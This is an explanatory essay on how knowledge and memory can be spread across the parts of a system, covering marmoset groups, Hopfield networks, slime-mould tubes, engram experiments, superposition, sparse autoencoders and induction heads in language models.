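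The odds that a monkey would solve a given task at least once were 7.5 times higher in a real group, with a wide confidence interval from 2.2 to 26. An odds ratio of 7.5 would raise a 30% chance to about 76%, so it does not mean "more than seven times more likely", as Sehner and colleagues describe it. Eight monkeys in real groups solved the hardest task 51 times between them, while two of the monkeys tested alone solved it, once each.

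The comparison between real and virtual groups depends on how we pool the scores of monkeys tested alone. Sehner and colleagues first scored each virtual group by the average share of food its members extracted. If one member got everything and three got nothing, the virtual group would score 25%, although in a real group that one monkey might have emptied every device. They therefore also compared each real group with the best solitary monkey from the matching virtual group. The real groups were not significantly faster than these monkeys to a first solution, but they extracted more food over all the sessions.

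The light experiments with shiners have such a baseline built in. The tracking score is an average over all the fish, so adding fish that ignored one another would not raise it. The increase with group size that Berdahl and colleagues found must therefore come from interaction.

But beating a virtual group doesn't show that the group has knowledge its members lack. Sehner and colleagues examined why the marmosets succeeded. They found that monkeys in groups approached new devices sooner, but this did not predict whether they would solve them. Successful monkeys needed about as many tries in a group as alone. The clearest difference was persistence. Monkeys that had not yet solved a task worked at it more in the 30 seconds after another monkey first succeeded than in the 30 seconds before.

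Being in a group kept the monkeys trying, and individual monkeys came to know the solution. So Sehner and colleagues don't call this "true collective problem-solving", which they define as requiring members to contribute different actions that are all necessary. Their tasks could not have shown it, because they designed each one so that a single monkey could complete it.

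## Memories stored in connections

A memory that outlasts the activity of a system's components needs a physical record, and the connections between them can provide one. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a simple network that stores patterns in its connections and recalls a whole pattern from part of it, much as a surname and a year can be enough to find a full journal reference.

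### Two patterns in eight units

Each unit in the network has the value +1 or −1 and has a connection to every other unit. (Hopfield mostly uses 0 and 1, but mentions this version, which makes the arithmetic simpler.) A pattern is a list of values, one for each unit. Suppose we store two patterns in eight units:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
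| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |

To find the weight between two units, we multiply their values in each pattern and add up the products:

w_ij = Σ x_i x_j, summed over the stored patterns.

No unit connects to itself. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if their values differ.

| Units | Product in A | Product in B | Weight |
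|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 and 5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Of the 28 weights, 12 equal 2 or −2 and the other 16 equal 0. The rule resembles the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

To recall a pattern, we give the units starting values and update them one at a time, in random order. To update a unit, we multiply the value of each other unit by the weight between the two and add the results. The unit becomes +1 if the total is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if it is 0.

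Suppose the network starts from pattern A with unit 1 flipped, (− + + + − − − −). Unit 1 has nonzero weights only to units 2, 7 and 8, so its total is 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6, and it changes back to +1. Any other unit that updates first keeps its value. Unit 2, for example, has a total of −2 + 2 + 2 = 2, so it stays at +1. The network therefore recovers pattern A whatever order the units update in.

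Hopfield proves that this process must come to rest. He defines a quantity called energy, by analogy with physics:

E = −Σ w_ij x_i x_j, summed over all pairs of units.

The terms that involve unit *i* add up to minus its value times its total. An update gives the unit the same sign as its total, which makes that product positive, so the energy falls whenever an update changes a unit. In the example, the energy is −12 with unit 1 flipped and −24 after it changes back. Eight units have only 256 possible states, so the energy can't fall forever, and the network stops in a state where no update would change anything. The proof requires the weight between two units to be the same in both directions.

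That final state is not always a pattern we stored. The mirror image of each pattern, with every sign reversed, is equally stable. In larger networks, mixtures of patterns can be stable too. When Hopfield stored five patterns in 30 units and started from random states, about 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and about 10% ended in a stable state with no obvious meaning.

Now suppose we cut the connection between units 1 and 2. In both patterns, each of these units loses a contribution of 2, so the size of its total falls from 6 to 4. The signs stay the same and the other units' totals don't change, so both patterns remain stable. The network can still correct unit 1 if we flip it. We could cut any two connections without making either pattern unstable.

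Both patterns contribute to every weight, even a weight of 0, which is 1 − 1, but no single weight contains a whole pattern. The weight of 2 between units 1 and 2 tells us that they agree in both patterns, but not whether they are + or −, or what the other six units do. Storing a third pattern would change all 28 weights by 1, so the pattern would have no particular location. Some philosophers argue from this kind of storage that a network has no separate beliefs. As with the bearings on the Palau, no single part contains the answer or is necessary for it.

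### Too many patterns

Patterns A and B agree in exactly half of their units, so their effects on each other cancel. Random patterns agree in only about half, so whatever doesn't cancel acts as noise.

Suppose a network of 100 units is in one of its stored patterns. That pattern pushes each unit towards its correct value with a strength of 99, one from each other unit. Every other stored pattern adds 99 contributions of +1 or −1, which behave like coin tosses. With *n* patterns, the noise from these contributions has a typical size of √(99(*n* − 1)), or about 20 for five patterns and 37 for 15. With 15 patterns, the noise outweighs the push of 99 in about one unit in 250. Each wrong unit weakens the push on all the others, so the errors can spread.

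In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network almost always recalled five random patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, it recalled about half with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into quite different patterns. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated a limit of about 0.14 for large networks whose units take the values +1 and −1, so a thousand units can store about 140 random patterns.

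If we keep adding patterns beyond the limit, the network loses all of them, old and new, because they share the same weights. Hopfield's simple remedy was to keep every weight between −3 and 3. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, and the network keeps the most recent.

An overloaded network's weights can still contain information about whether a pattern has occurred before, even when the network can no longer reproduce it. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, none was stable. But the units changed faster at first when the network started from an unfamiliar state, and this usually distinguished stored patterns from new ones.

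Patterns also interfere when they are too similar. In a network of 100 units, two patterns that differed in 30 units usually both survived, but two that differed in only 10 often merged. (Language models that represent many features with overlapping sets of neurons risk similar interference.) Later versions of the network store far more patterns because their update rule favours the closest match more strongly. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* notes that these models are closely related to transformers, the design behind most language models.

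### A record in the tubes of a slime mould

An organism without neurons can keep a record in its connections. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that it can grow to 900 square centimetres. Much of its body is a network of tubes, which contract rhythmically and push fluid back and forth.

In *Encoding memory in tube diameter hierarchy of living flow network*, Kramar and Alim (2021) placed a food source, usually a small pellet of dead bacteria, beside a Physarum network and photographed the network every three seconds. In one recording of several hours, the organism turned towards the food within 45 minutes, moved to it, ate nearly all of it and went on searching. A ring of thick tubes still marked where the food had been.

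Kramar and Alim studied how the record forms by measuring the tubes of networks that had not yet started to move, the largest of which had 2,165 tubes. They averaged out the contractions so that only lasting changes would show. Tubes near the food grew wider, some to twice their diameter, while thin tubes farther away mostly shrank. The new arrangement took about 15 minutes to form and lasted until the measurements ended at 45 minutes.

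They propose that food triggers the release of a substance that softens the tube walls. The fluid carries this substance through the network, and tubes that receive a lot of it expand. The total volume of fluid is fixed, so other tubes shrink. Wide tubes carry more fluid, which makes it easier for the organism to move its mass towards the food.

Two findings support this account. The widening spread at about 15 micrometres per second, which matches particles drifting in the fluid. Diffusion would have been slower, and a change in pressure would have travelled much faster. Kramar and Alim's model also predicted that distant tubes would respond later in networks that contract more slowly, and four data sets matched this prediction. But nobody has identified the substance. They suggest it is ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy.

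The evidence that Physarum later uses the record is weaker. To call the tubes a memory, we would want to know that where the organism found food before changes how it responds to new food. Kramar and Alim consider a direct test futile because no two networks are identical, so they looked at tubes that were already thick when new food arrived. Thick tubes that fluid from the food could reach quickly hardly shrank, while the thin tubes around them shrank drastically. An even thicker tube far from the food lost about half its diameter.

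So the existing tube widths affect how the network responds to new food, but the experiment doesn't show that earlier food made those tubes thick. Differences between networks seem a surmountable problem, since mice differ from one another too. Researchers could place the first food on a randomly chosen side of each of many networks, then test whether that side affects how the networks respond to later food.

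Physarum's record is like Hopfield's weights in that new food changes the same tubes that hold traces of earlier food. It is less scattered, though, because anyone looking at the network can see the thick ring. *Memory Formation in Adaptive Networks* (Bhattacharyya, Zwicker and Alim, 2022), a theoretical study, finds that links that vanish permanently can also record where a load was applied to a flow network.

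### Looking for memories in the brain

In 1904 the zoologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" for the lasting physical change that an experience leaves. The psychologist Karl Lashley spent decades looking for engrams in rats. He trained the rats to run mazes, damaged different parts of the cortex, and tested what they remembered. In his 1950 review, *In Search of the Engram*, he reported that he could not find a memory in any single place. How much a rat forgot depended mainly on how much cortex he had damaged, not on which part. According to *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*, he eventually compared the search to the hunt for Lewis Carroll's imaginary Snark.

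A Hopfield network would produce results similar to Lashley's, because its errors increase slowly as more connections fail, wherever they are. But so would a brain with several local memories. A rat can learn a maze by sight, smell and touch, and if it stores each of these in a different place, damage to one place leaves the other memories intact. Ablation alone can't easily distinguish a single memory spread over many parts from several memories stored in different places. Lashley's lesions were also mainly in the cortex, so they provide less evidence about the structures beneath it.

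Later researchers found that activating a small set of neurons can trigger a specific memory. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used mice whose active neurons produced a light-sensitive protein unless the mice were taking the drug doxycycline. They took the mice off the drug and gave them a foot shock in one chamber, which labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active during the experience. They then put the mice back on the drug, moved them to a different chamber, and shone light on the labelled cells through an optical fibre.

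The mice froze, a sign of fear, about 15% of the time when the light was on and significantly less when it was off. Freezing rose to about 35% when the researchers stimulated both sides of the brain, compared with about 60% for mice returned to a chamber where they had been shocked.

The controls make this convincing. Light had no such effect on mice that received no shock, or on mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. It also failed to frighten mice that had learned to fear one chamber but whose cells had been labelled during a visit to another. So stimulating just any set of hippocampal cells isn't enough to frighten a mouse that has been shocked.

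The experiment shows that activating these cells is sufficient for some recall. Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the cells are necessary, since other regions might trigger the memory by another route. To test whether the cells are necessary, researchers have to switch them off. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* cites an experiment by Denny and colleagues in which doing so reduced fear during recall.

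Neither kind of experiment shows that the cells store the memory. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* suggests that the labelled cells may activate neurons in the amygdala, and that those neurons hold the association between the chamber and the shock. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar.

The eight-unit network shows why triggering a memory is different from storing it. Suppose all eight units start at −1. If we switch units 1 and 3 to +1, the update rule produces pattern A. If we switch units 1 and 5 instead, it produces pattern B. The pair we switch determines which pattern the network recalls, but both patterns are stored in the weights. If we first set every weight to 0, switching either pair has no further effect.

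Stimulation can reveal a record that an animal no longer uses. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* reports that mice briefly trained with objects showed no sign of remembering the training a day later. When the researchers shone light on the outgoing connections of hippocampal cells that had been active during training, the mice spent more time exploring an object that had moved than one that had not. Without the light, the information was in the brain but did not affect what the mice did, so by the behavioural definition they did not know it.

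*Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* describes experiments that used light to test labelled cells in some of those regions. This distribution helps to reconcile Liu's results with Lashley's. Each region may contain a small, specific set of cells for a memory, and damage to one region still leaves the cells in others.

### Neurons that respond to one person

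Some neurons in the human brain are very selective. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from neurons in people with epilepsy. Doctors had already placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus, to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. One neuron responded to several pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Another responded to photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, and to her written name.

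The claim that no single component carries the information is false for these neurons. Anyone who recorded from the second neuron could often tell whether the patient was looking at Halle Berry. But many other neurons probably respond to her too, because if only one in a hundred million did, a study that sampled a thousand neurons would have had a one in 100,000 chance of finding it. The patients also saw only a small selection of pictures, so the same neurons may respond to people or things that were not shown.

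A neuron's selective response does not show where a memory is stored. In the eight-unit network, unit 3 is +1 in pattern A and −1 in pattern B, so its activity indicates which of the two patterns the network has recalled. A researcher recording from it might call it the "A unit", but the network could recall the rest of pattern A without it. Recording shows what information a neuron's activity carries, but finding out what happens to the memory when the neuron is lost requires a separate experiment.

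### Cells, synapses or patterns of connection

Long-term memories can survive periods when the brain is largely inactive, such as when surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, so they can't depend on continuous activity. Researchers still disagree about which lasting structures preserve them.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and in the strength of their synapses, the junctions between them. 46% agreed that it would be possible in principle to read even one specific memory from a complete static map of a brain, including its molecules, and about 32% disagreed.

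These survey results are some evidence of what neuroscientists think, although only 12% of the engram specialists and 7% of the others invited replied. The survey question also combined the pattern of connections with their strength, which some of the most interesting experiments try to separate.

In a 2015 experiment, Tomás Ryan and colleagues trained mice to fear a chamber and, just afterwards, gave them a drug that blocks the production of proteins. The drug prevented the usual lasting increase in synaptic strength, and the mice no longer froze when they returned to the chamber. But they did freeze when the researchers stimulated the labelled cells with light. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the memory had survived without the stronger synapses, in the pattern of connections between the labelled cells.

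Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, review this finding alongside reports of memories that survive metamorphosis in insects and head regrowth in flatworms. They conclude that molecules inside the cell, such as RNA or chemical marks on DNA, are the leading candidate for lasting storage. This conclusion seems premature, at least for Ryan's experiment. Mace and colleagues acknowledge that models based on the wiring avoid the difficulty.

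Hopfield's simulations show how a memory could survive the loss of precise connection strengths. He replaced every weight with its sign, which removed all differences in strength, and the network still recalled patterns. With nine patterns stored in 100 units, it made about as many errors as it had made with 12 before the change. So a memory that survives this loss may still be stored in the connections. The metamorphosis and regeneration studies are harder to explain this way, because the original connections largely break down.

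Attempts to transfer memories between animals also provide evidence for molecular storage. For example, RNA from trained sea slugs can make untrained slugs react more strongly to touch. Mace and colleagues note that researchers have transferred only simple kinds of memory. A stronger reflex is much simpler than the memory of a particular chamber, and could come from a general change in how excitable the cells are.

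In a 2025 study in *Science*, Marco Uytiepo and colleagues labelled hippocampal neurons that were active while mice learned, and later examined their connections directly by reconstructing the tissue with an electron microscope. The labelled neurons had more of a type of terminal that contacts several neurons at once, whether or not those neurons had been active during learning. They showed no strong preference for connecting to one another, whereas units in a Hopfield network that are active together develop stronger connections to each other.

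This is evidence against the simplest version of Hebb's idea, at least for the pathway they examined. But images of tissue can't show what the same neurons looked like before training, or which changes the mice needed in order to remember. To test which changes were needed, researchers would have to reverse one kind, leave the others in place, and see whether the memory survived.

Mace and colleagues suspect there is no single answer, because a brain could store the same memory in different ways at different times. For instance, fast chemical changes might hold it for minutes, and slower changes in genes or connections for years. If so, two experiments could support opposite conclusions about the same memory just because one tested it an hour after training and the other a month later.

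## How a neural network represents more features than it has neurons

Neurons as selective as the one that responded to Halle Berry seem to be rare in large language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe neurons that correspond to a single feature as "vanishingly rare" in some models and common in others. Many neurons in large language models are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting them one at a time is likely to mislead.

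Even a neuron that seems to have a clear meaning can be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. For each neuron, annotators looked at the set of sentences that activated it most strongly, and they found a common pattern in 80% of these sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random mixtures of neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. Annotators confidently described one neuron in three incompatible ways, depending on which collection of texts the sentences came from.

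### One neuron per concept, or a pattern across many

The simplest way to represent concepts is to give each its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept is represented by a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten concepts in a local code, where each concept has its own neuron. In a distributed code, where each concept is a pattern across all the neurons, they can represent up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, *n* neurons can represent *n* concepts in a local code and up to 2ⁿ in a distributed one, so the distributed limit for 20 neurons is more than a million.

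The comparison overstates the advantage of the distributed code, because a local code can represent several concepts at once by switching on several neurons. It then also uses all 1,024 patterns, one for each combination of its ten concepts. If every pattern stands for a different concept, the network can represent only one concept at a time, so the distributed code has an advantage only when few concepts are present together. Hinton and colleagues make the same point in terms of information. A neuron that is on half the time conveys up to 1 bit, but one that is on 1% of the time conveys only 0.08 bits, so a local code for rare concepts leaves most of its capacity unused.

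The main example is the position of a dot on a surface. If 10,000 neurons each respond to a separate small square, they can distinguish 100 positions in each direction. If each neuron responds to a large circle instead, and the circles overlap, a single neuron locates the dot less precisely but the combination of active neurons locates it more precisely. This is because the pattern of active neurons changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle, and a moving dot crosses more edges when the circles are larger. For features with *k* adjustable properties, the accuracy is proportional to *nr*ᵏ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of neurons and *r* is the radius. With six properties, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

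The scheme fails when many dots are close together, because each circle then contains several of them and the pattern no longer shows where each one is.

### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent each feature as a direction across many neurons, and can represent more features than they have neurons because the directions can overlap.

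Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent three features. We can treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and give the features three directions 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present. We read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adding the results. A neuron in the next layer can do this by using the coordinates as its weights, and it can also replace negative totals with zero.

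| Features present | Activations | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the other two read −0.5, and the cut-off removes this error completely. With two present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, which a more elaborate readout could correct. With all three present, no readout can recover them, because the activations are the same as when no feature is present.

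Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. If features 1 and 2 get a neuron each and the network always treats feature 3 as absent, the average squared error is *p*. In the shared arrangement, the squared error is 0.5 when two features are present (each is off by 0.5) and 3 when all three are, so the average is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. At *p* = 50%, sharing is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.50. At 10% it is much better, with 0.017 against 0.1, and at 1% its error is more than 60 times smaller.

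Rarity alone isn't enough. If two features are each present only 1% of the time but always appear together, the network will misread them whenever they appear.

Features can overlap less in larger layers. With many more features than neurons, the largest overlap between two directions is at least about 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of neurons. This minimum is exactly 0.5 for two neurons and three features, as in the example, and about 0.016 for 4,096 neurons. One feature can therefore disturb another very little in the larger layer, but many small disturbances can still add up, as they did in the overloaded Hopfield network.

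### What small networks learn

Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks find such arrangements by themselves. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them:

reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀW*f* + *b*),

where *f* lists the features' values, the columns of W are their directions, *b* is a set of offsets, and ReLU is the cut-off at zero. Training adjusted W and *b* to reduce the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

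When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. In further experiments, small networks could also compute with superposed features, for instance by taking their absolute values.

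These experiments show that superposition can arise through ordinary training, without anyone designing the directions. But the researchers chose the features and made them rare, and they say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance and describes an intermediate case in which directions overlap but the network still leaves out some features.

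A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and we rotate both features' directions together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and there are only as many features as neurons. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition rather than rotations or other causes.

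### Evidence from full-size models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for superposition in four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. They examined the final layer, which has one direction for each token (a word or fragment of a word) the model can predict. A model may have more than fifty thousand tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

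Liu, Liu and Gore's toy model predicts that the squared overlaps, and the prediction errors they cause, shrink in proportion to 1/*m* as the model's width *m* grows. In the real language models, the squared overlaps shrank at roughly this rate. The part of the error that depends on size fell as 1/*m* to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. They conclude that language models are strongly superposed and that this helps explain why larger models do better.

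The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so that result doesn't show that training arranged the directions well. The study also treats tokens as the features and measures only the output layer, where the designers fixed the number of tokens in advance. It doesn't test whether the middle layers represent more concepts than they have neurons.

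Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied the early layers of Pythia, a family of open models. They found that single neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not try to show that the models represented more features than they had neurons.

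Another approach tests a consequence of superposition. If features overlap, an attacker might make many tiny changes to an input that all push the network toward the same wrong answer. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that attacks followed the overlaps between the features' directions. When they gave a network as many dimensions as it had classes to distinguish, the overlaps disappeared and all 1,000 attacks failed. Their evidence from larger image models is only correlational.

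*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to the caloric theory of heat, which was useful for a time but turned out to be wrong. That seems a fair description of its status in the middle layers, although superposition has been observed in the toy models.

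### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, researchers want to find them without knowing in advance what they are. They usually do this by training a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network, on the original network's activations.

Its input is *h*, the list of activations in one layer at one position in a text. Training typically uses hundreds of millions of such lists. The autoencoder converts each one into a much longer list *z*, which is mostly zeros, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

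*z* = ReLU(U*h* + *b*), rebuilt *h* = D*z* + *c*.

U and D are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are offsets. Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and each entry of *z* specifies how much of that direction to add. In the original design, training minimises

(squared difference between *h* and its rebuilt version) + λ × (sum of the entries of *z*),

where λ sets how heavily to penalise large or numerous entries.

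The three-feature example shows why the penalty is needed. The three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (2, 1, 1) rebuild exactly the same activations as (1, 0, 0). Only the penalty favours (1, 0, 0), the simpler explanation, because its strengths add up to 1 instead of 4.

The result is a dictionary of directions and, for each input, a short list of the ones that are active. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction and try to describe what it responds to. They call the entries of *z* latents because no one has yet shown that any of them is a feature of the model.

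*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. These numbers don't count the model's features, because researchers choose the dictionary's size. The developers of Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 autoencoders, warn that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

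Chess is a better test because we know the board position. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a model that had learned to continue lists of chess moves. They could reconstruct the board from the latents with a score of 0.85 out of 1. The score was only 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a model with random weights, so the latents capture something the model learned. But linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to read named facts from the activations, scored 0.98.

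### Where the autoencoders fall short

Good reconstruction is poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two popular designs accounted for about 67% of the variation but recovered only three of the directions. A third design recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as we would expect in language, recovery ranged from 7% to 43%.

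The same researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts frozen at random values, or with directions that could barely move. On a test of how accurately written descriptions predict when a latent is active, these restricted versions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. On a test of how well a single latent identifies a concept, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. They did as well as the trained autoencoder on a test that changed the model's answers by editing latents. These tests therefore can't mainly measure whether the directions are right.

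However, in a task where researchers already knew which facts the model used, a trained autoencoder was much better for controlling the model's behaviour than one with frozen random directions.

Simple probes, which are classifiers built directly on the activations, are also hard to beat. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with classifiers built on latents. They expected latents to help most with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. On average, the simple probes won in all four conditions, although latents did better on some datasets. The researchers also found that advantages reported earlier disappeared against stronger baselines, but they say they don't mean this as a wholesale critique.

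Autoencoders are worse than probes at detecting named properties, so anyone who already knows what to look for should probably start with a probe. But a probe can only look for a property that someone has thought to name and label. An autoencoder might turn up one that nobody expected, so it can still be useful for exploration.

Some errors come from the penalty. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". The autoencoder needs two latents to reconstruct the activations for "short" correctly, but it can lower the penalty by merging both directions into the latent for "short". The latent for "starts with S" then doesn't activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2, an open Google model. When they switched off the latent for "short", the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply, while no other latent had much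 effect. Someone who relied on the "starts with S" latent would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't detected the first letter.

This could happen even if the two directions were at right angles, so it isn't evidence against superposition. It shows that a good theory of how a network stores features doesn't guarantee a good method for finding them.

### Does any component represent the knowledge?

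No single neuron in Pythia reliably identified the compound word, but a weighted sum of three neurons did. Such a sum is a direction in the network's activation space, so a direction can carry information that no single neuron does. Knowledge in a network can therefore look emergent only because we chose neurons as the components, which is worth checking before we call it emergent.

The claim that no part represents what the whole knows can also fail when the parts are neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in Pythia that detect French text. When they switched one off, the prediction error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model hardly needs the neuron, even though the neuron carries the information, presumably because the model can get the same information elsewhere. Superposition doesn't settle whether a single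 neuron represents a feature either. In the three-feature example, if only one feature is ever present at a time, neuron 2 is positive only when that feature is feature 2. If we turned all three directions by 15 degrees, it would be positive for feature 1 as well.

A direction is arguably not a part of the network, since it is only a way of reading all the neurons together. If any calculation on the full set of activations counted as a part, the claim that a whole can know what none of its parts represents would be false by definition.

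But a direction permits only a weighted sum, which rules out some computations. In the toy network, for example, a weighted sum of units A and B can show that exactly one switch is on, but a weighted sum of the switches themselves cannot. Directions are also a natural choice because the next neuron can read one in a single step. Counting them as components lets us ask at which layer a piece of information becomes available to the rest of the network.

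We also have to show that the network uses the direction. In a 2026 report, Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into a mixture of a few directions tied to words the model might produce, and a remainder. The mixture accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's mixture put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. This suggests that a small set of directions can carry most of what a model uses for a task, though nobody seems to have replicated the result and the models are proprietary.

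### Features that are not single directions

Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. A circle suits questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" because adding days means moving around it. But Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the direction that points at Monday, and no other single direction keeps all the days in order. Representing the day properly therefore takes at least a plane, which takes two directions to define.

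In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing the activations in this plane with those from another question had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. So the models' answers depend on the plane, though the models may not calculate by moving round the circle. Prieto and colleagues (2026) have shown that compressing twelve ordinary, correlated features can produce a similar circle, so each month could still be represented by a single direction.

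*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic challenge. It compares small networks that produce the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting, and others came from ordinary training. In the Picbreeder networks, the inner units corresponded to sensible parts and symmetries of the picture. In the trained networks, the same regularity appeared in several disconnected pieces, and unrelated parts of the picture depended on one another. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, and suspect that large models have it too.

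Features in superposition are hard to identify from single neurons, but examining directions or planes in the model's activations would reveal them. If a representation is fractured, there may be no such direction or plane. For example, a model could handle the same concept one way in legal texts and another way in recipes, in which case no single neuron or direction would represent the concept.

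There is still little evidence for this in language models. Each network in the comparison draws only one picture, and units can look entangled just because the features are rotated, a possibility the paper discusses in an appendix. Autoencoders can't easily settle the question either. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that one simple fact, which of two positions a name occupied in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of texts. This looks like a fractured representation, but they also showed that autoencoder training can favour such splitting by itself. On artificial data with only two true features, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better than the best dictionary of two latents.

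## Skills produced by several parts of a language model together

We can know which features a network represents without knowing how it uses them. Some skills need several components, each working on another's output. The best-understood case in language models involves two attention heads.

### Continuing a sequence the model has never seen

Given the made-up words "blim tok rud fen blim", a language model will probably predict "tok", because "tok" followed "blim" last time. It can't have memorised that pair in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace this ability to two attention heads in different layers. The first marks each word with the word before it:

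| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | blim | tok | rud | fen | blim |
| Mark | none | after blim | after tok | after rud | after fen |

At position 5 the current word is "blim", so the second head looks for an earlier position marked "after blim". It finds position 2 and copies the word there, which makes "tok" a more likely prediction.

Neither head can do this alone. At position 5 the first head supplies only the previous word, "fen". Without the marks, the second head could at best find the earlier "blim" at position 1, which has no information about "tok" because attention heads move information only from earlier positions to later ones. The second head must also be in a later layer so that it can use the first head's output. This fits the finding that such heads occur in models with two layers of attention heads but not in models with one.

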